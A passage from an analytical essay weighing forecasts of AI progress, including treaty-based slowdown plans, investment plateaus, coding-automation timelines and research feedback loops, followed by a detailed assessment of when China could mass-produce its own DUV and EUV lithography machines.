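The authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo says it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. Mowshowitz says anyone who thinks America or China would never agree should start working on an alternative. He adds that the American government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded just as far-fetched a few months earlier. The LessWrong reviewer compares the problem with nuclear arms control in the late 1940s.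 The case against a deal looked about as strong then, and an early American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, was not hopelessly far from success. But a real nuclear agreement took a long time, and Plan A has only a few years.

By late July 2026 Kokotajlo had changed his mind about where to start. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This plan doesn't need a treaty at the outset, but it doesn't answer Friedman's objection, because Congress would still have to accept a smaller lead before China had promised anything.

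If half of such deals fail or degrade within ten years, the chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and keeps to it until 2040 is only about 2.5% to 10%. That outcome is unlikely even by the authors' own numbers, so the plan is more useful as a detailed list of what a delay would require than as a forecast.

### When investment dries up

AI progress could also slow without anyone deciding that it should. The Plateau is one of five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organizations control the best AI. The Plateau begins with companies releasing better and better reasoning models from mid-2025 to early 2026.

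Demand then falls short of expectations. AI works well for writing and translation, but most other uses need expensive adaptation, security reviews and staff training. The economic transformation that companies promised turns out to be a series of small improvements. Rising international tension and an uncertain economy make private investors more cautious, and they stop funding huge new training facilities.

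The mechanism is plausible because it is the industry's growth cycle in reverse. Disappointing products bring in less revenue, which pays for fewer chips, so the next model improves less and disappoints customers again. This can happen whenever models improve more slowly than investors expected, even if researchers haven't reached a fundamental limit.

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, rather than levelling off as predicted. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who predict an imminent wall for deep learning have a terrible record, because AI has overcome every barrier they named within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. Dean's story depends on this barrier too, but Kokotajlo believes it matters less for AI research, where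 companies can generate large amounts of data.

A plateau could still come later. The more companies spend on data centers, the more revenue they need to justify the next round of spending, so even a modest slowdown in sales could badly hurt investment. What followed would depend on why progress had stopped. If money were the only problem, a cheaper training method could restart progress quickly, since the data centers and most of the researchers would still be there. If the known methods had stopped producing better models, businesses could spend many years learning to use the models they already had.

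### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect a slow transition even if AI methods keep improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the work of turning those methods into useful products, and the changes that people and organizations make to use the products. A breakthrough can greatly speed up progress in methods and hardly affect the other two.

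Electric motors are their best historical example. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. Better motors could not have saved them most of that work.

Mistakes slow adoption further when they can hurt people. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. A hospital that has been through this will test the next tool for longer, and a regulator may require it to. Much of what an AI would need to know about a workplace is also missing from training data because nobody has written it down.

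This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and government offices, but weaker for superintelligence, because an AI company can be the first to use its own AI. It doesn't need a regulator's permission to let AI write its code, and its staff are unusually keen to try. Kokotajlo complains that the companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. If they succeeded, AI could become superintelligent while most hospitals were still testing models from a few years earlier.

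Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan return to the question in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that superintelligence would follow, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Deciding which research to pursue is open-ended, so if the gap lasts, AI could take over a laboratory's programming while people still decide what it researches.

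Dean relies on nearly the same gap, but in both of his branches it closes soon after AI masters coding. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to plan on it closing so soon, and they doubt that intelligence alone brings much power over a world full of people, laws and machines. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, holds a similar view and says each side finds the other's intuition baffling.

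Each view leads to a different policy. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is coming soon, but he agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A, since they would see it as having real downsides while preventing something that isn't about to happen. Kapoor and his colleagues want governments to reform institutions and make society better at absorbing shocks. That would be useful whether or not superintelligence is coming soon, but it wouldn't stop a company from automating its own research.

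### When robots set the pace

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, published in three parts on his blog in early 2025, combines very capable AI with slow physical change. Laine extends the trends of the time and deliberately makes very specific guesses. In his scenario, AI improves steadily, without one big jump, and people get used to each step before the next arrives. Office work largely disappears in the 2030s. Physical work takes longer to automate because the robots have to be built first, and much of that decade is spent building an economy that can run on them.

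Superintelligence and a transformed economy don't have to arrive in the same year. Laine's scenario illustrates this, as does the argument Alexander's skeptics make about factories and permits.

The length of the wait is much less certain. Plan A says robot production could grow so fast that governments would need to limit it to a fourfold increase each year. Even at that limit, production would rise more than a thousandfold in five years. The LessWrong reviewer expects slower economic growth than Plan A does, at 30% to 60% a year, but even 30% would double the economy in less than three years. If either estimate is close, the shortage of robots would delay the transformation by years, but hardly by several decades.

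| Account | What makes change slow | When superintelligence arrives | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | A treaty between the United States and China | 2040, instead of 2030 | No single country or company, because open research lets others catch up |
| The Plateau | Expensive deployment, then a loss of investment | Not while the stall lasts | The established AI companies |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Organizations, laws and working habits | No date, and they don't assume it will arrive | They don't predict a leader |
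| Laine | The time it takes to build robots and factories | During the 2030s, with gradual physical effects | A few large AI companies |

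## How late coding is automated, and how fast progress runs afterwards

When Dean posted his story in November 2025, a date in the 2030s was an ordinary forecast even among people known for expecting powerful AI soon. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence was 2035, and Kokotajlo's was 2030. Both have since moved their dates earlier, mostly because AI has improved at coding faster than they expected.

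### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025 that put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

The new model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need and when a leading company will have that much. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. At first the estimate came from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task an AI can complete. But nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers, and forecasters disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will come faster than the last. Thomas Kwa notes in METR's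 *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the assumption about doublings could by itself move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a history of its authors' median forecasts, in response to newspapers that had reported the December model as a dramatic shift to later dates. The history shows a smaller shift. Since April 2025, the median for general AI had moved later by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and about three and a half for Lifland. Some reporters had also mistaken the default dates on the model's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's. Over a longer period, both men's medians have moved earlier by much more than this, and Lifland's was 2060 as recently as 2021.

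The team also compares the pace of real-world progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. If progress that takes six months in the story takes a year in reality, the pace is 50%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%. A simple average of the 15 numerical predictions would give 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team averaged by category instead.

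The predictions varied a lot in accuracy. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, so it moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

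The missing progress on SWE-bench came within a year. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, about as high as the test can usefully measure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also says that most people he meets at the leading companies now write all their code through AI.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project explained that new models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, this change in his opinion of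 what automation requires brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two methods that don't rely on time horizons. Its preferred method starts with the speed-up programmers get from AI, which is 2 if they work twice as fast with it as without it. The method subtracts one, to leave only AI's contribution, and assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals.

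Kokotajlo's median guesses are a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 once AI can replace the programmers, and a doubling time of five months for AI's contribution, which is the speed-up minus 1. That contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The resulting estimate is that AI can replace the programmers in spring 2028.

These inputs are uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but the earlier survey covered only heavy users of its coding tool, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x. It thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

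Even large errors in the starting point don't bring the date close to Dean's. If today's speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give spring 2030. With a starting speed-up of 2, AI's contribution would have to double every 18 months, instead of every five months, for companies to automate coding in January 2033.

A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection. A large speed-up means that programmers get much more done with AI, but a company can dismiss them only if AI can also do the work they have left. If AI does its share almost instantly, a speed-up of 20 means that people still do a twentieth of the tasks. The team's model assumes that AI will eventually learn to do those too. If some of them are much harder than the rest, companies could still need a few programmers for years after the speed-up passes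 20.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index was rising by about 15 points a year. The team guesses how much a company would earn when it first has an automated coder, then works out when revenue will reach that level.

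All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

The August update also raised the estimated pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Part of the rise may come from a change in the scoring, since the team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, on which the story had scored badly. At 75%, the 21 months between the story's publication and the start of 2027 become 28, so the automated coder would arrive in the summer of 2027. The story was less accurate about mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, as far as the team could tell, and the leading American companies' security was worse than OpenBrain's.

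Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast for the first time in August, gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That puts a 20% chance on the five years in between, which include Dean's date. All the August forecasts assume that only technical difficulty slows AI down. A war or a strict law would make a date in the 2030s more likely.

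Kwa's model gives a date close to Dean's. It has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its assumptions are deliberately conservative. Its median date for AI to do 99% of AI research, including the coding, is in 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A 2033 date for automating coding alone is therefore still plausible, but it is now a late forecast.

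### How Dean's other dates have held up

Revenue is higher than in both the story that Dean posted as romeo and *AI 2027*. The leading company in *AI 2027* reaches $55 billion a year in 2026, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion by the end of October.

Task length is harder to score. METR's time horizons are ahead of Dean's schedule, but his dates depend on how well AI does real work. METR's studies of programmers offer some evidence on that. In an early one, which the AI Futures Project mentions in its grading of *AI 2027*, open-source developers took longer over their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. METR later found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. That is probably an underestimate, but it is still small compared with the growth in time horizons.

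The studies support Dean's claim that AI does better on tests than in real work. They can't confirm his date of early 2030 for AI that completes realistic eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, because they measured how fast people worked with AI's help, not how long a task AI could finish alone.

Dean's remaining claim is that AI speeds up research as a whole by 40% in early 2030. According to the August update, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated that AI makes the human labor in AI research 1.7 times as productive. Research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because staff who work 70% faster still have to wait for their computers. Companies may therefore not have reached Dean's 40% yet.

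### The feedback loop and what slows it

Better AI can do more of the work of AI research, which produces better AI. Kwa's model expresses this loop in one line:

Yearly improvement in *S* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))ᵃ × *C*ᶻ × *S*¹⁻ᵇ

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half of all the tasks, researchers have twice as much time for each of the rest. At 99%, they have a hundred times as much. More efficient software raises *f*, which makes *S* improve faster.

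The exponents determine how strong the loop is. Kwa's assumptions imply that *a*, the exponent on labor, is between about 0.1 and 0.35. With the same computers, a hundred times as much labor would produce only 1.6 to 5 times as much research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold estimate for the superhuman coder is at the top of that range. Greenblatt's figure of 1.7 would make research only 5% to 20% faster, so progress may not have reached Dean's 40% yet.

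The exponent *b* measures how much harder improvements get as researchers use up the easy ones. If *b* is 0.5, each further percentage gain is ten times as hard once software is a hundred times as efficient. The loop can keep accelerating only if research grows faster than this difficulty.

Skeptics of a fast takeoff stress computing power more than any other bottleneck. Astral Codex Ten says about half of AI's improvement since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so making algorithms improve ten times as fast would make AI improve about five times as fast, even with no new chips. Skeptics reply that researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work. Kwa's model supports their view on this point. Research output still rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, but more of the increase comes from computing power than from labor. New computers take years to build, so they can't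 drive a takeoff that lasts only a few months.

Research taste could partly make up for scarce computing power, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Kwa leaves taste out of his model and says takeoff could therefore be faster than it predicts. In August, Halstead cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tests of research taste. Those tests used tasks with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence of whether an AI can recognize a promising idea whose value will take a year to confirm.

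The AI Futures Project also found a delay it had overlooked. A company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method. Including this step made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gives a 25% chance that other overlooked delays put at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at almost everything. But the forecasting model leaves out the help AI could give with designing and making chips. Halstead thinks including it would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

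Forecasting models include little about data, the bottleneck that matters most in Dean's slow branch. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland suspects that treating it separately would make his dates a little later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test that uses a complex board game to see whether AI can learn from experience. The results suggest that it has difficulty doing so. If it still does when AI automates coding, further progress may have to wait for data from real work.

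### What AI already does in research

OpenAI now uses AI throughout its research. In September 2026, alongside its report *Research acceleration*, the company announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work for every day that a person worked. This figure doesn't measure how useful the work was.

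The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own after receiving a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained mainly to predict text into a useful assistant or agent. So AI can sometimes carry out a whole stage of model development without help.

But one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. People had also already decided that Luna was worth training, so the example provides little evidence about research taste.

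According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of method, with people making fewer than a tenth of the decisions about direction. It also said that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. Dean's fast branch depends on AI making one of those major changes itself, so even very good incremental work is only weak evidence for that branch.

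### Signs of a fast or a slow takeoff

Revenue and time horizons rise steeply in the history that Dean's two branches share, so readers can't use them to judge which branch is more likely. If these measures keep rising as they did in 2026, coding automation will probably come well before 2033, but either branch could follow.

Tests of whether AI can invent new research methods would be more useful. If new models could regularly match human inventions that appeared after their training, the fast branch would become much more likely. It would become even more likely if the inventions let AI learn from far less data, because the branch depends on that breakthrough. Another sign would be a company's software improving several times faster with about the same computing power for experiments. If Kwa's exponents are right, labor alone shouldn't produce that speedup, so better research taste would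 be the likely explanation.

The slow branch would look more likely if programmers became ten times as fast with AI while algorithms kept improving at about the same rate. It would also look more likely if models improved mainly at the jobs where companies had many customers, and got better at a new kind of work only after months of doing it. Epoch AI's board game is harder to interpret because it matters how many games a model needs to play to master it. Needing thousands would fit the slow branch, while needing only a handful would suggest that the data shortage was ending.

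## When China could make its own advanced lithography machines

China takes the lead in Dean's slow branch partly because it no longer needs foreign chipmaking equipment. Lithography machines are the hardest to replace. Chinese factories already make 7 nm chips, which TSMC first produced in 2018, but they print them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Export controls keep ASML's best models out of China, so Chinese chipmakers can expand only as fast as they can import older machines or get working domestic ones.

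### How light prints a circuit

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and projects a smaller image of that pattern onto a wafer. A coating on the wafer, called photoresist, changes chemically where the light lands. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or add new material, and the wafer returns to the lithography machine for its next layer. Finer patterns generally need light with a shorter wavelength.

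The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (nm). In an immersion DUV machine, a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer focuses the light more sharply. Such a machine can print the features of a 28 nm chip in one exposure, according to TrendForce (2026). ("28 nm" names a generation of chips, not the size of any part.) For a 7 nm chip, the factory has to divide a layer's pattern among several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. The extra exposures take longer, and more chips come out faulty because each exposure must line up almost perfectly with the others.

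Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. ASML had to redesign its machines completely to use it, as Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* explains. Glass and even air absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps them in a vacuum. To produce the light, lasers hit droplets of molten tin up to 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. An EUV machine costs more than $200 million, compared with nearly $90 million for an immersion DUV machine.

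With its own immersion DUV machines, China could make many more 7 nm chips without asking the Dutch government for permission. But it needs EUV machines to make much better chips in large numbers. TSMC, which uses EUV, has already reached 2 nm.

### From a prototype to a production line

ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung did not use EUV to make commercial chips until 2019. A prototype shows that the physics works, but a chip factory, or fab, also needs the machine to process wafers quickly, run for weeks without stopping and align every layer accurately. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* makes the same point about throughput, the number of wafers a machine processes per hour. If the light is too dim, each exposure takes longer, so a machine that prints perfect patterns can still be too slow for commercial use.

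Toolmakers solve most of these problems inside working fabs, because many faults appear only after thousands of wafers. ASML worked so closely with TSMC to develop EUV that the TSMC director responsible for EUV described the two companies as "one team". TSMC, Intel and Samsung also invested in ASML to sustain the work through more than a decade without commercial production. Canon and Nikon also tried to develop EUV but never made a profitable machine.

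China has already had trouble with this step on much simpler machines. SMEE, the state-backed company that long led Chinese lithography, built a prototype DUV machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold hardly any since. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had verified the country's lithography machines, but "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine".

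### Dean's dates and the speed they need

In the story Dean posted as romeo, China has reliable mass production with its own 7 nm-capable DUV machines in the second half of 2027. In the first half of 2031, it is mass-producing 5 nm and 3 nm wafers with its own EUV machines. Dean measures this progress by how many years China is behind ASML. He starts with SMEE's announcement of a 28 nm-class machine in 2023, about 15 years after ASML had one. The lag falls to 13 years in 2027 and 8 in 2031.

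These lags imply that China moves from ASML's 2008 level to its 2014 level between 2023 and 2027, covering six years of ASML's progress in four, or 1.5 times ASML's speed. His DUV and EUV dates are about three and a half years apart, and the lag shrinks by five years in that time. China therefore covers eight and a half years of ASML's progress over that period, at about 2.4 times ASML's speed.

Dean's figures are higher, at twice ASML's pace in 2027 and four times its pace in 2031. They make more sense as China's speed at each date than as averages over the preceding years. In the slow branch, Chinese lithography has fully caught up by early 2034. To close an eight-year gap in just under three years while ASML keeps advancing, China would have to move nearly four times as fast as ASML. The figures are therefore roughly consistent, but only if China keeps accelerating as the machines get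 harder to build.

He justifies the speed partly by comparing budgets. ASML spent about $30 billion on research and development from 2000 to 2024, and its staff put in about 300,000 years of work. In the story, two Chinese projects each spend more than $10 billion a year by 2027 and employ about 10,000 people. Together they would match ASML's spending in a year and a half but would need 15 years to match its staff's years of work. The dates therefore depend on China getting much of ASML's knowledge in other ways, such as hiring its former employees, taking its machines apart and stealing its designs.

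After talking to some experts, Dean moved this path from his 50th percentile to about his 30th, which left about a 70% chance that China would take longer. He also thought that Metaculus forecasts made his dates look plausible. One of these, *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), had a median of November 2027 from 27 forecasters. But the question is about a "fully functional" machine, and a single prototype might count, so the forecast is weak evidence for a mass-production date.

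### What ASML's history suggests

In June 2026 Dean, with Low and Turner, published a much more careful forecast, the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Its two milestones are large-scale commercial use of Chinese DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and of Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips. Dean, Low and Turner ask when China would reach each milestone if it took as long as ASML and its customers did.

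The forecast estimates the date in two ways. The industry-level method measures how long the world's chip industry took to get from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and adds that time to the date when China started. The product-level method matches China's best current machine to the old ASML machine it resembles, and adds the time ASML needed to get from there to the milestone. For DUV, the best Chinese machine was a 28 nm prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company in Huawei's network of suppliers. Each method gives an early and a late date, depending on which events it counts from.

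| Milestone and method | How long it took outside China | Starting point in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV, industry-level (early) | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018 | SMEE's founding in 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV, industry-level (late) | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine in 1991 to 2018 | SMEE's first machine of that type in 2011 | 2038 |
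| 7 nm DUV, product-level (early) | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to its first 7 nm-capable one in 2015 | Yuliangsheng's prototype in 2025 | 2033 |
| 7 nm DUV, product-level (late) | 11 years, from the 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018 | Yuliangsheng's prototype in 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry-level (early) | 23 years, from an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020 | The Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 | 2038 |
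| 5 nm EUV, industry-level (late) | The same 23 years | Serious commercial work from 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product-level (early) | 12 years, from a 2008 demonstration machine to 2020 | A Chinese prototype in 2025 | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV, product-level (late) | 14 years, from a 2006 demonstration machine to 2020 | A Chinese prototype in 2025 | 2039 |

The two midpoints for DUV are close, at 2035 and between 2034 and 2035. For EUV they are 2041 and 2038. The paper concludes that anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong reason. This also applies to Dean's own earlier date for DUV.

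The real uncertainty is wider than these ranges. The authors have only one company's history to work with, and they assume in every row that China takes exactly as long as the original developers did. The dates differ only because the rows use different start and end points. The earliest DUV date also counts from the founding of SMEE, which started almost from scratch, whereas ASML grew out of an existing project at Philips. The authors offer the dates as a starting point for readers to adjust.

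The product-level dates also make Dean's DUV date harder to believe than his EUV date. If Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's machines of 2007, China would have to make eight to eleven years of progress in about two and a half to meet the DUV date, which is three to four times ASML's pace. The EUV date requires 12 to 14 years of progress in about six, or slightly more than twice ASML's pace. If China moved twice as fast as ASML from 2025, as Dean says, it would have 7 nm DUV in 2029 or 2030, at least a year later than his date, and EUV in 2031 or 2032, close to his date.

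### Why China might be faster or slower

China's biggest advantage is knowing what worked for ASML. ASML tried making its EUV plasma from liquid xenon before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can read decades of published research and study the DUV machines China has already imported. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and a former employee took company secrets to China, although ASML thought that theft was probably not material to its business.

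People may matter more than documents, because much of the skill isn't written down. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, became a global competitor after Liang Mong Song and a group of engineers joined it from TSMC and Samsung. People involved in China's EUV project said its prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

Money is also less of a problem for China than it was for ASML. ASML's suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable, but China's government wants the machines whatever they cost. The third phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of the targets. Chinese fabs might want more than 100 machines a year to make AI chips, compared with tens for ASML's early EUV customers.

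AI could help in ways that weren't available to ASML when it developed EUV. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already write some of it. Better simulations might replace some physical tests. But engineers still have to polish mirrors, run wafers and wait to see which parts fail.

China could also try another way of making the light. A group at Tsinghua University wants to generate it with a particle accelerator, using a method called steady-state microbunching, and has reportedly received money for a test site. If the method worked, China might avoid the difficult tin-droplet source, but it would still need the rest of the machine, including the mirrors and wafer stages.

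The main reason to expect slower progress is that Chinese fabs have not wanted to use Chinese lithography machines. An ASML machine makes more wafers with fewer faults, so a fab that can get one has little reason to buy a Chinese one. A toolmaker learns how its machines fail only when fabs run them. Export controls have weakened this obstacle by cutting SMIC off from new ASML machines, and the government can tell fabs to cooperate. But China's chipmakers have less experience than ASML's partners did, so when a wafer comes out badly, they may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused the fault.

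China's other weakness is its suppliers. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, which were world leaders before EUV existed. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university laboratories. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for ordinary DUV machines and have barely started on EUV photoresist. A machine needs all its parts, so rapid progress on light sources doesn't help much if the mirrors are five years behind.

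China should reach the prototype stage faster than ASML did, because most of its advantages shorten the search for a design that works. It should save much less time turning that design into a dependable product, since most of its disadvantages make that step harder. If this is right, news about prototypes will regularly make China look closer to production than it is.

### The first domestic immersion machines

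On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines. A day later, Reuters identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023, and reported that it had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, in The Straits Times). Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027.

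Aishengna's planned output is tiny for mass production. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, so Aishengna's planned output over two years would equal about ten weeks of ASML's. The Chinese machines also depend on critical imported parts, especially from Japan. Delays at Chinese suppliers had already slowed production in 2026.

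The first five machines have reached customers, and fabs have started validating them as 28 nm machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). This is real progress, because earlier Chinese machines failed at this stage. SMIC had been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025. The merger of teams suggests that the government now divides its money among fewer rivals.

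But the machine in Dean's story is more advanced than a 28 nm one. Tom's Hardware compares Yuliangsheng's machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, the first in ASML's main line of immersion machines, and expects that getting below 10 nm would take redesigned machines and several more years. To meet Dean's date, China would have to finish that work and start mass production by the end of 2027, which looks very unlikely with only about 20 machines planned for that year.

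Chinese industry leaders have less ambitious plans. In a journal article about the five-year plan to 2030, academics and executives suggested reliable production at 28 nm and 14 nm and a trial 7 nm line, all with domestic equipment. Even if China meets those goals, it would still be testing in 2030 what, in Dean's story, it is mass-producing in 2027. Large-scale production might then follow in the early 2030s, at the early end of the ASML-based range.

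SMEE reported more encouraging results in November 2026, though for older technology. It told an import fair in Shanghai that its dry machines, which don't use water and print larger features, had helped to produce more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese chipmakers. The machines were available for work more than 92% of the time, according to *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. If the company's figures are right, Chinese fabs are more willing to use domestic lithography than the June forecast assumed, at least for the easier layers of a chip. The figures don't show that SMEE can build a good immersion machine.

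### EUV light but no EUV chips

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had finished building a prototype EUV machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Daily Sabah also ran the story, as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could produce EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediary companies. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart and reassembling them to learn how they worked.

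The government wanted working chips from this prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to the Reuters text on SemiWiki. Some later coverage mistook this for a mass-production target. If the first working chips appear in 2030, Dean's date for mass production is at most about a year and a half later. ASML took much longer than that to get from its first demonstration machines to commercial chips.

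The Shenzhen machine puts China ahead of Dean's story in one respect, because promising EUV prototypes don't appear in the story until early 2029. But the machine relies on salvaged parts, which can't support a production line. The June forecast therefore compares it to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, not to ASML's first full prototype of 2010.

In October 2026, a startup called Langdao Silex showed a domestic EUV light source at a fair in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as just over 15 watts. The company says the source can run for more than 100 hours and that 90% of its components are Chinese. It did not switch the source on at the fair, so these figures are the company's own claims.

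Langdao's 15 watts may not be comparable to the 10 watts or so in ASML's demonstration equipment of 2007. Langdao seems to measure power at the plasma, while ASML measures it where the light enters the rest of the machine, and much of the light is lost before that point. Early versions of ASML's first high-volume EUV machine had 125 to 150 watts at that point, which was still far too little for high-volume production.

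聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟* reports that Langdao's staff expect to need three to five years to commercialize even a low-power source. They said that import restrictions affected the remaining 10% of parts and that Chinese versions were less stable. On this schedule, the low-power source would be ready between 2029 and 2031. If other Chinese projects are no further along, Dean's factories would be producing 3 nm wafers at about the time China got its first commercial light source, which would be a low-power one.

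Other projects might be further along in secret. *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing its own EUV lithography. But Yu has an interest in sounding confident. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two South Korean professors on why China publicizes prototypes. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China wants to persuade the United States that export restrictions don't work. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money.

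Ahn also mentions that Esol, a South Korean company, has made an EUV light source for inspection equipment and printed a pattern. Nobody takes this as a sign that South Korea is about to compete with ASML.

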